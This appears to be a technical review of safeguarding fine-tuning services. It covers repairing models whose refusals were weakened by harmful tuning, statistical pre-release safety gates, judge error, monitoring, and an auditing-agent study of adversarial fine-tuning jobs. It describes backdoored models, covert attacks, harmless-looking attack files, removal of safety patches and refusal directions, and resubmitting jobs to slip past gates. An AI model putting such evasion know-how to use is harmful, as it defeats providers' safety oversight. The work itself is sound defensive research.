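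Their own method, Panacea, looks for a change to the weights that does more good and less damage. If $g(w)$ is the model's loss on the customer's data and $h(w)$ its loss on the provider's harmful examples, Panacea solves

$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon)-h(w)\big)-g(w)$$

The weights $w$ should fit the customer's data, while a small perturbation $\varepsilon$, no larger than $\rho$, should make harmful answers as improbable as possible. For given weights, the best small perturbation follows the gradient of the harmful loss:

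$$\varepsilon=\rho\,\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}$$

The program recalculates $\varepsilon$ at every training step and adds the last version to the finished weights. Most of the safety improvement comes from this final addition. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the addition reduced the attack success rate on Llama-2-7B from 44.3% to 20.1%, and accuracy on mathematics rose slightly, from 16.0% to 16.7%.

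In the comparison where Safe LoRA had no effect, Panacea cut the average attack success rate from 43.5% to 23.7%, while average accuracy barely changed (54.7% to 54.5%). With Antidote, the attack success rate was 30.5% and accuracy was 52.2%. But part of the case for repair doesn't apply to Panacea, because the provider has to modify the training run to use it. Each training step needs three gradients instead of one, and the provider can't apply the method to a model that is already trained.

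### Retraining on one safety example

The cheapest form of retraining uses a single example. Zhang, He and colleagues reported in *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026) that this could restore a model's refusals in about a minute without reducing its performance on the customer's task.

They began with 256 harmful requests from 11 categories, each paired with a refusal written by Llama-2-7B-Chat. To choose among them, they gave each example a value $w_i$ of 1 if they used it and 0 if they didn't. If $\theta_0$ is the original model, $\theta^*$ the customer's tuned model and $\theta(w)$ the result of training $\theta^*$ further on the chosen examples, the best choice minimizes

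$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{harm}}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{task}}}D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta^*}\,\Vert\,\pi_{\theta(w)}\big)$$

plus a small term that stabilizes the search. $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models' probabilities. The repaired model should therefore respond like the original to harmful requests and like the customer's model to ordinary ones.

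This calculation requires separate sets of harmful and ordinary data, and a provider couldn't reliably split a customer's file that way. But the researchers used the same example in their main experiments on different models and datasets, so a provider could use its own data to choose one in advance. Their example was a vague request for help getting past security checks, followed by a short refusal, and the repair consists of training the model on it for ten epochs.

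General refusal examples worked better than specific ones. Tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples had raised its attack success rate to 95.2%. Retraining it on any one of three general refusals lowered the rate to between 0% and 0.3%, but retraining it on a refusal to write malware lowered the rate only to 16.4%.

#### Why one example might be enough

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by the shape of the safety gradient, the change to the weights that a safety example calls for. Any matrix $g$ can be written as a sum of simple pieces, each with its own direction and size:

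$$g_{\text{safe}}\approx\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The sizes $\sigma_i$ are ordered from largest to smallest. If the first few are much larger than the others, the gradient is close to low-rank, so it pushes the weights in only a few directions. In four models, the 20 largest pieces, out of thousands of possible directions, accounted for between 86% and 95% of the gradient's total squared size.

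One safety example can replace hundreds if they all push the weights in roughly the same few directions. The directions for the chosen example overlapped with those for the full set by 0.85 to 0.94, where 1 is complete overlap. The main safety directions also ran almost opposite to those of harmful training, which would explain why such a small correction can cancel a lot of damage.

They add a mathematical argument about speed. If the loss curves sharply in only about $r$ directions, and its gradient stays large wherever the loss is far from its minimum, the number of training steps needed to come within $\epsilon$ of the minimum grows at most in proportion to

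$$r\cdot\frac{\ell}{\mu}\cdot\log\frac{L(\theta_0)-L^*}{\epsilon}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $L^*$ its minimum, $\ell$ the sharpest curvature and $\mu$ a measure of how steep the slope is. The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula. This fits the experiments, in which Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights all recovered within ten epochs.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the repair works. Each token adds a rank-one term to the gradient of each weight matrix, so a short example will have a low-rank gradient whatever its subject. The overlap measure also rises automatically when the full set covers more directions. As Seth and colleagues note, other researchers have found that changes for safety and for capability can't be separated so neatly.

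#### Results

The table gives attack success rates before tuning, after tuning and after the one-example repair.

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% → 95.5% → 0% | 23.6% → 98.5% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 98.8% → 10.0% |
| 1,000 harmful examples | 1.5% → 99.4% → 0% | 23.6% → 100% → 17.0% | 12.1% → 100% → 10.6% |
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% → 30.9% → 0% | 23.6% → 45.2% → 18.5% | 12.1% → 33.9% → 10.3% |
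| School mathematics | 1.5% → 7.6% → 0% | 23.6% → 29.4% → 16.4% | 12.1% → 14.5% → 9.1% |

Utility hardly changed. On the summaries and the mathematics, the repair cost at most 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also repaired GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service. Tuning on database queries had raised its attack success rate from 0% to 12.4%, and the repair brought it back to 0%. Its score on the task went from 100.0 to 99.8. This repair used ten safety examples, the fewest OpenAI accepts. In another test, tuning GPT-4.1 on 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 96.4%, and the repair again reduced it to 0%. OpenAI's checks had apparently neither rejected the harmful file nor blocked the model.

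The researchers compared their repair with seven other methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which they had tuned on the same kind of database queries. The last column gives the extra time on a graphics processor.

| Method | Attack success rate | Task score | Extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain tuning | 15.4% | 99.4 | – |
| Vaccine | 14.6% | 99.4 | 1.09 |
| Lisa | 12.0% | 94.3 | 0.20 |
| Antidote | 10.8% | 92.5 | 0.04 |
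| BackdoorAlign | 6.9% | 91.5 | 0.21 |
| Constraint on the first few tokens | 3.3% | 98.5 | 0.25 |
| DirectionAlign | 2.1% | 96.8 | 1.33 |
| STAR-DSS | 0% | 99.0 | 2.45 |
| One safety example | 0% | 99.4 | 0.02 |

BackdoorAlign adds safety examples that start with a secret phrase to the training data, and the provider later adds the same phrase to requests. DirectionAlign resets some of the tuned weights to their original values. STAR-DSS scores the safety of each token during training and adjusts what the model learns from it.

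Zhang and colleagues ran all these methods themselves, so the results in the table depend on how well they set up the competing methods. The table also covers only one clean, narrow task, and doesn't show which method works best against a malicious customer.

### Training a patch in advance

With TRACE, which Li and colleagues released in July 2026, the provider does nearly all the work before any customer arrives. The provider trains one patch for each base model, then adds that patch to every model tuned from that base.

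To train the patch, the provider simulates what a bad customer might do. It starts with a copy of the base model and a patch $\phi$ that is initially zero, then alternates between damaging the copy and improving the patch. In the damaging step, it switches the patch off and trains the copy on a batch of harmful examples and a batch of ordinary ones:

$$\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta_\theta\nabla_\theta L(\theta_{t-1};\ B_{\text{harm}},B_{\text{task}})$$

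In the repairing step, it freezes the damaged copy, switches the patch on, and trains only the patch, this time on refusals and ordinary examples:

$$\phi_t=\phi_{t-1}-\eta_\phi\nabla_\phi L(\theta_t+\phi_{t-1};\ B_{\text{refusal}},B_{\text{task}})$$

$L$ is the usual fine-tuning loss, the $B$s are batches of data, and the $\eta$s are learning rates. The patch has to keep working at every stage as the copy becomes more harmful. The provider then serves each customer $\theta_{\text{tuned}}+\phi$.

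The patch needs to be trained on the model at different levels of damage. In one test, a model tuned on harmful data gave safe answers to 9.6% of harmful requests without repair and 100% with the full patch. The rate was 16.0% with a patch trained only on the undamaged model and 9.0% with one trained only on the most damaged version. Leaving the ordinary examples out of either step produced a patch that made the model repeat the same tokens endlessly.

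Li and colleagues trained every weight of their test models, not just an adapter, on three harmful datasets of different sizes and origins. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests after each repair, for 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples.

| Repair | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82%, 90%, 89% | 97%, 95%, 98% |
| RESTA | 1%, 85%, 92% | 90%, 97%, 97% |
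| Safe LoRA | 82%, 92%, 77% | 96%, 47%, 62% |
| One safety example | 0%, 33%, 87% | 64%, 47%, 98% |
| TRACE | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 0%, 0% |

When the data mixed harmful examples with an ordinary task, TRACE left at most 6% of answers unsafe and kept task scores within 1.7 points of those without repair. Safe LoRA did much better on these mixed files than on purely harmful ones, but on one of them Llama's summary score fell from 47 to 8.

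Training the patch took about 21 minutes, and adding it to a customer's model took 0.41 seconds. The one-example repair took 15 seconds per customer. Both methods are fast enough even for a provider with thousands of customers.

Zhang and colleagues reported that the one-example repair produced complete recovery on Llama even after 1,000 harmful examples. In the TRACE experiments, the same repair left 87% of answers unsafe and cut Llama's score on clean database queries from 81 to 19. The two groups used different harmful data, training settings and test questions, any of which could explain why their results conflict. In each paper, the researchers ran the rival methods themselves, and their own method did best. Seth and colleagues describe this as a general problem with repair research, since researchers typically test a method on their own damaged models with their own judge.

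TRACE's results also need independent checking. Li and colleagues tested only two models, both of modest size. The patch held up well when they varied the training length from 5 to 30 epochs, with at most 1.3% of answers unsafe. But they didn't vary the learning rate in the same way, so they haven't shown that the patch works whatever settings a customer chooses. All of these results also depend on the tests detecting any harmful behaviour that survived the repair.

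### Refusals of harmless requests

A repaired model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing anything that sounds dangerous. It would then refuse to tell a nurse what dose of a drug is fatal, or a company's security team how a type of attack works. To detect this, researchers have to ask the model harmless questions that sound alarming and count the refusals.

The main experiments on Safe LoRA, Antidote, Panacea, the one-example repair and TRACE didn't test whether the repaired models reject harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues noticed such rejections when they applied too strong a correction, but they didn't measure them at the normal strength. Li and colleagues leave this test to future work.

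The utility tests in these papers would mostly miss unnecessary refusals. A request to summarize a chat between friends or write a database query rarely sounds dangerous, so a model that refused every question about drugs or hacking could still score 99 out of 100. The claim that repair does not reduce utility therefore holds only for customers whose work resembles the tasks tested.

There is some reason to suspect that the repaired models refuse more of everything, including harmless requests. The one-example repair lowered Mistral 7B's attack success rate to 16.4%, below its original 23.6%, and the other two models also ended below where they started. The repaired models may instead have become better at recognizing harmful requests. But TRACE's patch learns to answer every harmful request with the same refusal sentence. Its ordinary training examples discourage blanket refusal, but they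 may include few harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Han and Takahashi did measure these refusals, using three public sets of harmless prompts. On the Llama models, their adapter improved safety with little change in how often the models refused harmless requests. The Qwen models were harder to repair. On average, tuning had made them refuse more harmless requests without making them less safe, and an adapter that encourages refusal is unsuited to that problem. For these models, the versions of the adapter that improved safety most tended to cause more wrongful refusals or a greater loss of general ability.

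Some customers also tune a model partly to stop unnecessary refusals. One public variant of Llama-3.2-1B, tuned for writing code, scored 12.6 points better than Meta's version at accepting harmless requests. A repair could easily reverse that gain, and the customer would see only that the model had become less helpful.

A provider should therefore ask the original, tuned and repaired models the same harmless questions that sound alarming. If the repaired model refuses more of them than the original did, the repair is too strong. SafeTune makes this easier because it reports refusals on about 1,000 such prompts separately from refusals of harmful requests.

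*The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) reports that further safety training sometimes made models with robust safeguards less safe, which weakens the argument for repairing every model. Providers would do better to test each model first and repair only the damaged ones. They would still not need to judge the customer's intentions, but they would need an accurate test.

### Who can repair a model and who can undo it

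Repair works best when the provider keeps the weights. The provider can then add the patch after training and serve only the repaired model, as Li and colleagues assume, so a malicious customer can't remove the patch or compare the weights with and without it. The provider would have to repair every checkpoint that a customer can deploy, and repeat the repair after any further training, but this would add little work because each repair takes less than a second.

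A customer who holds the weights can decline the repair. Someone who downloaded a tuned model from Thinking Machines, for example, would not have to apply it. If the host had already repaired the model, a customer who also had the unrepaired weights could use those instead. Han and Takahashi made their adapter removable so that a company can undo the repair if it causes trouble, but a malicious customer could remove it too.

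The knowledge needed for repair can also help an attacker. Han and Takahashi cite earlier work in which removing the refusal direction from Qwen chat models raised the attack success rate to about 80%. They acknowledge that publishing safety adapters carries a similar risk.

Honest customers can repair their own models, sometimes without access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues repaired GPT-4.1 as ordinary OpenAI customers by running a second tuning job on ten safety examples. With open models, a company can use a library such as SafeTune if it has the tuned model and the original versions to compare it with. Such repairs would suit the developers of a school chatbot who had not meant to weaken its refusals, but someone would need to tell them to check.

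## The case for testing the finished model before release

A release gate checks every customer's model, including those of customers who would never think to ask for a safety test. It tests what the model does, so it can catch damage whether it came from harmful examples that a screen missed, harmless examples that weakened refusals, or a repair that failed. The provider doesn't need to read the training file or know what the customer intended.

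Testing is also attractive because the effects of fine-tuning are hard to predict from the training data. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automated judge flagged 17.9% of the tuned model's Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before, while the English rate showed no clear change. The Korean rate rose about as much when they left out all the Korean examples. A reviewer who saw only harmless English and Chinese examples would be unlikely to expect a problem in Korean, but a test in Korean would reveal it.

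A pre-release test also leaves the models that pass it unchanged, whereas constrained training and repair can make a model worse at the customer's task. But a customer whose model is blocked learns at best which category it failed, not which training examples caused the failure. A test with poor questions or limits can miss severe damage, as OpenAI's apparently did with a version of GPT-4.1 that researchers had tuned on 100 harmful examples.

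### From test requests to a verdict

The provider sends the tuned model a private set of harmful requests, sorted into categories such as hate and self-harm. A judge, usually another language model, labels each answer as harmful or acceptable. A program counts the harmful answers in each category, and the provider withholds the model if any count exceeds the limit for its category. The pre-release checks at OpenAI and Microsoft broadly follow this pattern.

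Suppose the gate sends 100 requests in a category and blocks the model if more than five answers are harmful. Let $q$ be the model's true failure rate, meaning the share of answers that would be harmful if the provider could send an unlimited number of similar requests. If the 100 requests are a random sample and the judge makes no mistakes, the chance of a block is

$$P(\text{block}) = 1-\sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{100}{k}q^k(1-q)^{100-k}$$

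The gate wrongly blocks 8.1% of models with a true rate of 3% and wrongly passes 29.1% of models with a true rate of 7%.

A good model tested in 13 categories, as at OpenAI, has 13 chances to fail by bad luck. The table assumes that the model has the same true rate in every category and that the results are independent.

| True failure rate | Chance that a given category causes a block | Chance that at least one of 13 does |
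|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 18.4% |
| 3% | 8.1% | 66.6% |
| 5% | 38.4% | 99.8% |
| 7% | 70.9% | over 99.9% |

A model with a 3% failure rate in all 13 categories, well within the limit, therefore fails the test two times out of three. The test is very good at catching broad damage, but a model with a 7% failure rate in one category and no failures in the others still passes 29% of the time.

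The provider could allow eight failures per category instead of five. That would cut the chance of wrongly blocking the 3% model to about 4%, but the model with one bad category would then pass 73% of the time. Sending more requests reduces both errors. With 500 requests per category (6,500 in total) and the same 5% limit, the gate would wrongly block the 3% model about 7% of the time and wrongly pass the model with one bad category about 4% of the time.

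### When the judge makes mistakes

If the judge flags a share $d$ of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the gate sees a failure rate of

$$f+(d-f)\,q$$

If the test detects 90% of failures ($d=90\%$) and wrongly flags 3% of acceptable responses ($f=3\%$), a model that really fails 3% of the time appears to fail 5.6% of the time. In a category of 100 requests, the gate would block this model about 50% of the time, compared with 8% if the test made no errors.

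Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a correction. People label a small sample of answers, which gives estimates of $d$ and $f$. The provider then treats the model as unsafe unless the results give strong evidence otherwise. If $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable true rate and $\alpha'=f+(d-f)\alpha$ is how that rate would look to the judge, the model passes only if its observed rate is below

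$$\alpha'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{\alpha'(1-\alpha')}{n}+\frac{\alpha^2 d(1-d)}{n_1}+\frac{(1-\alpha)^2 f(1-f)}{n_0}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test requests, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of answers that people labelled harmful and harmless. The factor 1.645 keeps the chance of passing a model exactly at the limit to about 5%. A simple rule that allows up to five failures in 100 would pass such a model 62% of the time, even with a perfect judge.

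This protection also means that a customer's model can fail even when its true rate is below the limit. With a 5% limit, 500 requests, the same judge, and 100 harmful and 400 harmless labelled answers, the cutoff is an observed rate of about 5.0%. A model with a true rate of 1% would pass roughly nine times in ten, but one with a true rate of 3% would pass less than a third of the time.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates hold for the model under test, but fine-tuning can change them. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice school science questions. Its accuracy rose from 86% to 91%, but Llama Guard 3 flagged 35.8% of its answers to harmful requests, up from 6.8% before tuning. The researchers read outputs from models tuned this way and found that many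 were single letters, because the models had learned to answer every prompt as if it were a multiple-choice question. Llama Guard often labelled these meaningless replies unsafe.

A company that fine-tunes a model on a harmless science quiz could have it rejected because of such an error. The provider could reduce the risk by setting aside answers that give no usable help before it counts failures. It should also write some harmful requests in the customer's own format, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest, since a model that replies "C" to an open question might still pick a harmful option from a list.

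Automated judges have other known weaknesses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that they substantially overestimate the success of adversarial attacks compared with human reviewers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that judges are poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, but better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. OpenAI has a separate category for advice, so the same numerical limit could be much less reliable for advice than for violence.

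### The study of 150 checkpoints

A score can also change for reasons unrelated to the customer's data. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equally large subset of Alpaca. They ran each combination with five random seeds, which control random factors such as the order of the examples, and saved a checkpoint after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. They got another 50 by tuning Llama on its own answers to the same questions.

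The researchers sent each checkpoint 440 harmful requests at each of two temperatures and measured the share it fulfilled. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words, and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

The largest gap between seeds was for Llama tuned on Dolly for four epochs, which fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, although the data and settings were identical. Scores also varied when the researchers repeated the test on a single model at a temperature of 0.7. This variation was generally larger for tuned models than for the originals.

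Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 always increased Llama's average score, but the ranges for different seeds overlapped so much that someone with only one model might have concluded the opposite. The change made no clear difference to Mistral. With more epochs, scores rose or stayed at their raised level in all four combinations. Vishnubhotla and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on the earlier study, later saw safety generally worsen in the first two epochs and then recover, except in Llama-3.2-1B. They mainly used Llama Guard to count harmful answers, whereas the earlier study counted fulfilled requests, which may explain some of the difference.

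This variation would not have changed the result for the worst models, since one that fulfils 73% of harmful requests should fail any safety test. For a model near the limit, however, a difference of two or three points can change the verdict. A single pass-or-fail test is therefore reasonable evidence about severe damage but weak evidence about mild damage. A provider should also test at the temperatures customers can choose, as Fraser and colleagues recommend, because a model that passes at temperature zero may fail at a higher setting.

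Counting failures can also hide how severe they are. Versions of GPT-4o-mini tuned through OpenAI's service fulfilled fewer harmful requests on average than the original, which Fraser and colleagues take as a sign that OpenAI had added safeguards. But when the tuned models did comply, they sometimes wrote more toxic answers, including a threat to kill someone for voting. A pre-release test could account for this by giving severe failures more weight.

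### Repeated tests and repeated attempts

A customer whose model fails can resubmit the same data with a new seed. If the true rate is 7% in one category and the gate uses new test requests each time, the chance of passing at least once is 64% in three attempts and 82% in five. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail the gate, so the extra attempts could be free. A provider could prevent this by combining the results whenever someone resubmits nearly the same file.

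Safety tests can also go wrong for honest customers. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had once passed now failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. In another thread, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again*, the safety test crashed after three attempts, and the customer couldn't tell whether the finished model was usable. A gate needs a separate verdict for a crashed test, so that customers don't mistake a technical fault for a harmful model.

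Testing one model several times costs much less than training several models. Fraser and colleagues paid $17.42 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and $37.95 to fine-tune it on Dolly, so training with five seeds would cost about $87 on Alpaca and $190 on Dolly. The provider only has to judge the model the customer will use, so it doesn't need to train the others.

Repeated tests still take time. In an OpenAI job log that Fraser and colleagues published, training took about 42 minutes and the safety test another 13. Five such tests in a row would take just over an hour, longer than the training. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but use just as much computing power.

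With a fixed number of test answers, a provider usually gets a better estimate by using new requests than by repeating old ones. Both average out the randomness in individual answers, but new requests also reduce the error that comes from which requests were included in the gate.

Repeating requests helps find those that a model only sometimes refuses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, put 876 harmful requests to four models 20 times each, with various seeds and temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of response (refusal, partial help or full compliance). With Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer at temperature 0 matched the majority of five answers 98.7% of the time. At temperature 1, it matched only 90.3% of the time, and using three answers raised this to 94.8%.

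However, a gate shouldn't pass a model just because it refuses a request most of the time. If a model gives harmful help one time in five, a user who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting it. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request in which the model had complied at least once. In 69% of them, the expected number of tries before it complied was five or fewer. For the most dangerous categories, the provider should therefore repeat each request and count any harmful answer as a failure.

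### A fixed limit or a comparison with the original

A pre-release test can apply the same limit to every model, or it can compare the tuned model with the original. These two rules can lead to opposite decisions. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned models on school mathematics, the share of flagged answers fell from 27.0% to 8.5% for Qwen3-4B and rose from 5.1% to 6.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. A fixed limit of 8% would block Qwen, even though tuning made it much safer, and pass Llama, which tuning made slightly less safe. A rule against any increase would pass Qwen and block Llama.

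A fixed limit makes sense from the user's point of view, because harmful advice is just as harmful whether or not the original model would have given it. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the original is fairer to the customer, who isn't responsible for the original's faults. It also catches a model that has become much worse but is still under the limit.

Comparing the models can also be statistically efficient, because both answer the same requests and the provider can focus on those where the verdict changed. In one of Nikkumbh and colleagues' runs, the judge's verdict changed on 53 of the 291 Korean requests, with 47 answers newly flagged and six no longer flagged. If tuning had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split this uneven would occur less than once in 100 million tests (McNemar's test).

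The judge's errors do not necessarily cancel out, even though it marks both models. Three native Korean speakers read answers from the two models without knowing which was which. All three found more harmful answers from the tuned model, but the increases they found were only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. The judge also flagged the tuned model's answers to harmless Korean requests more often, by 5.5 percentage points. Those requests were written to sound dangerous, and nobody checked the answers, so some of the additional flagged answers may really have been harmful. Nikkumbh and colleagues recommend running harmless requests through the same judge, testing every language the model will serve, and asking a native speaker to read a sample.

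The choice of test requests can even change whether a tuned model looks more or less safe than the original. Llama 3.1 8B tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench, the set Fraser and colleagues used, but less safe on another set of clearly harmful requests. Seth and colleagues likewise warn against relying on a single benchmark.

A provider that compares models should always use its own original model as the baseline. OpenAI lets customers tune a model that they have already tuned. If each version were compared only with the one before and could be three points worse, five rounds could make the model 15 points worse without triggering a block.

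The two rules work well together. The provider could set a fixed limit for the most serious harms, such as sexual content involving minors, and for other harms block tuned models that are clearly worse than the original. The provider shouldn't offer an original model for tuning if it exceeds the fixed limit.

### Monitoring after release

A test before release can miss rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer to one request in 1,000, a test of 100 requests has only a 9.5% chance of finding any. After release, thousands of users will probably encounter more of these answers.

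The weights of a hosted model don't change after release, so repeating the same test would add little. Monitoring helps because it provides new evidence from users' conversations or fresh test requests. But a provider that runs an ordinary statistical test every week will eventually get a false alarm.

Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed a test that avoids this problem. It works like a series of bets that the two models behave differently. The bettor starts with wealth $W_0=1$, and after each new request the wealth becomes

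$$W_t=W_{t-1}\cdot\frac{1+\phi(b_t)-\phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

Here $b_t$ is a score, such as toxicity, for the original model's answer, and $b'_t$ is the score for the tuned model's. A small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier answers how the scores differ, and $\epsilon$ is the largest difference the provider will tolerate. If the real difference is no larger than $\epsilon$, the bettor can't expect to make money, and the chance that the wealth *ever* reaches 20 is at most 5%. The provider can therefore check the wealth after every request and raise an alarm as soon as it reaches 20.

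The researchers removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B to varying degrees. The test detected the change in almost 80% of cases with up to 2,000 requests, even for the versions closest to the original. It needed fewer requests when the change was larger. The false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

The tolerance matters in a commercial service. At the strictest setting, the test flagged all five models the researchers had tuned on ordinary tasks. Tuning had made those models more toxic on average, so the alarms were correct, but a provider that acted on every small change would block many customers. Richter and colleagues also say their test isn't designed to find backdoors.

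Providers can also monitor a model's internal activations while it runs, using small classifiers called probes. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that probes detected covert misuse of fine-tuned models with over 99% accuracy.

Monitoring also produces false alarms. While Fraser and colleagues were testing their GPT-4o-mini models, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because ten of the test requests asked for political persuasion. They had to leave those requests out. OpenAI tells customers to run their own safety tests, so it needs a way to recognise such tests before acting against an account.

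## Which checks catch harmful jobs when every example looks harmless

A malicious customer can send a file in which every example looks harmless and get back a model that passes an ordinary safety test. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) compared screening the file, testing the model and combinations of the two on such jobs. At a false positive rate of 1%, reading the file or running a standard test alone caught about a fifth of the harmful jobs, and the best combination caught just over half.

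### Thirteen tuned models and one auditor

The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make 13 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Eight reproduced attacks from earlier research. The other five were trained on harmless data: Alpaca, a general question-and-answer set called HelpSteer, protein sequences, texts in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

The detection rates below cover only attacks that OpenAI's own checks missed, since all eight had passed them. A provider's detection rate across all harmful jobs should be higher, because ordinary filters catch the blatant ones.

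OpenAI's public moderation tool flagged nothing in six of the eight adversarial files. The examples it flagged in the other two were ordinary ones that also appear in HelpSteer, a harmless job in which the tool flags 10.75% of examples. A provider that relied on the tool would have been more suspicious of HelpSteer than of most of the attacks.

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4, working as an agent that chose which tools to use and in what order. It could read training examples one at a time or request a summary from a smaller model, which went through the whole file and copied out anything suspicious. It could put the same question to the tuned model and the original, and it could write and run code. It could also run a standard benchmark, the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, or adapt that benchmark to resemble the training data.

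Each audit ended with a risk score from 0 to 10. A provider would choose a threshold and block any model whose score reached it. Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, so every set had 160 audits of adversarial models and 100 of harmless ones.

The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates.

| What the auditor could use | 0% | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
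| Questions to the models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Data, questions and standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Data, questions and file summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Data, questions, adapted benchmark and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
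| All of these, plus code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

### Why the file and the test work better together

Many of the adversarial models misbehaved only under certain conditions, which the auditor could learn from the training data. The next table shows how often some of the models gave harmful answers in individual audits, first on the standard benchmark and then on a version the auditor adapted to the customer's file.

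| Tuned model | Standard benchmark | Adapted benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, ten examples from the 2023 study | 10.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o with a backdoor | 6.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1, attack from *No, of Course I Can!* | 0.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4.1, 1% adversarial examples | 2.3% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4.1, Alpaca (harmless) | 7.3% | – |

On the standard benchmark, the Alpaca model scored worse than the models from three of the four attacks. A fixed limit strict enough to block the backdoored model would also have blocked the Alpaca model. Comparing each model with its original wouldn't have helped much, since untuned GPT-4.1 scored 5.3%, above two of the models that attackers could use.

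On the same version of the adapted benchmark, one tuned model gave harmful answers 51.0% of the time and the original model 5.3%, so the customer's training, rather than the adaptation, must account for most of the difference.

An auditor who reads the training file can see that the dataset is odd without knowing whether training on it damaged the model, and many legitimate customers have odd datasets. Testing the model can settle the question if the auditor knows what to test for.

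The auditor also has to find the adversarial examples in the file. An audit with the data and questions alone lasted about 24 turns, and the auditor saw one example each time it looked at the data. If 1% of a file is adversarial, an auditor that reads 20 random examples has an 18% chance of seeing at least one adversarial example. The summary solved this problem, and Egler and colleagues credit it with catching the attack that used so few adversarial examples.

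OpenAI and Microsoft check both the data and the finished model, but their published rules don't indicate that one check informs the other. A provider could pass notes from the data review to the person or system that designs the model test. Microsoft would have to change its procedure to do this, because it doesn't store the training data for its safety evaluation.

### How firm is the 56% figure?

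The 1% false positive rate depends on a single audit. When the auditor had all the tools, one of its 100 audits of harmless models reached the threshold score of 9. If several more had scored 9, the researchers would have needed a stricter threshold, and with no false positives the same auditor detected only 6.2% of attacks.

Something like this seems to have happened to the auditor that had every tool except code. It detected 4.2% at a false positive rate of 1% but 59.5% at 5%. With code, the figures were 56.2% and 60.1%. The ability to run code can hardly be worth 52 points at one setting and less than one point at the other, so the gap probably comes from a few harmless audits that scored 9 in one set and 8 in the other. (No whole number of audits out of 160 comes to 4.2%, so the researchers probably interpolated between two thresholds.)

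The 100 audits also covered only five harmless models. Repeating an audit 20 times shows how consistent the auditor is, but it is weak evidence of how the auditor would judge the thousands of other datasets that customers might send. Even if the auditor had cleared all five models every time, five jobs would be too few to rule out a false positive rate of 40%. A provider would want to try the auditor on several hundred past jobs before letting it block new ones.

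The results in the 5% column are steadier, and the main result still holds there. Data and testing together detected 58% to 60% of attacks, compared with 43.1% for the data alone and 29.4% for the standard benchmark alone. But adapting the benchmark no longer helps (57.6% with the adapted version, 58.8% with the standard one). It helps only when the provider tolerates almost no false alarms, though that is probably how a commercial service would want to run the check.

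Extra tools also raised the scores of some harmless models. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen audit of an adversarial model scores higher than a randomly chosen audit of a harmless one, with ties counting half. It was 0.849 with the data alone and 0.865 with the adapted benchmark, but 0.811 with everything, so giving the auditor more tools does not always help.

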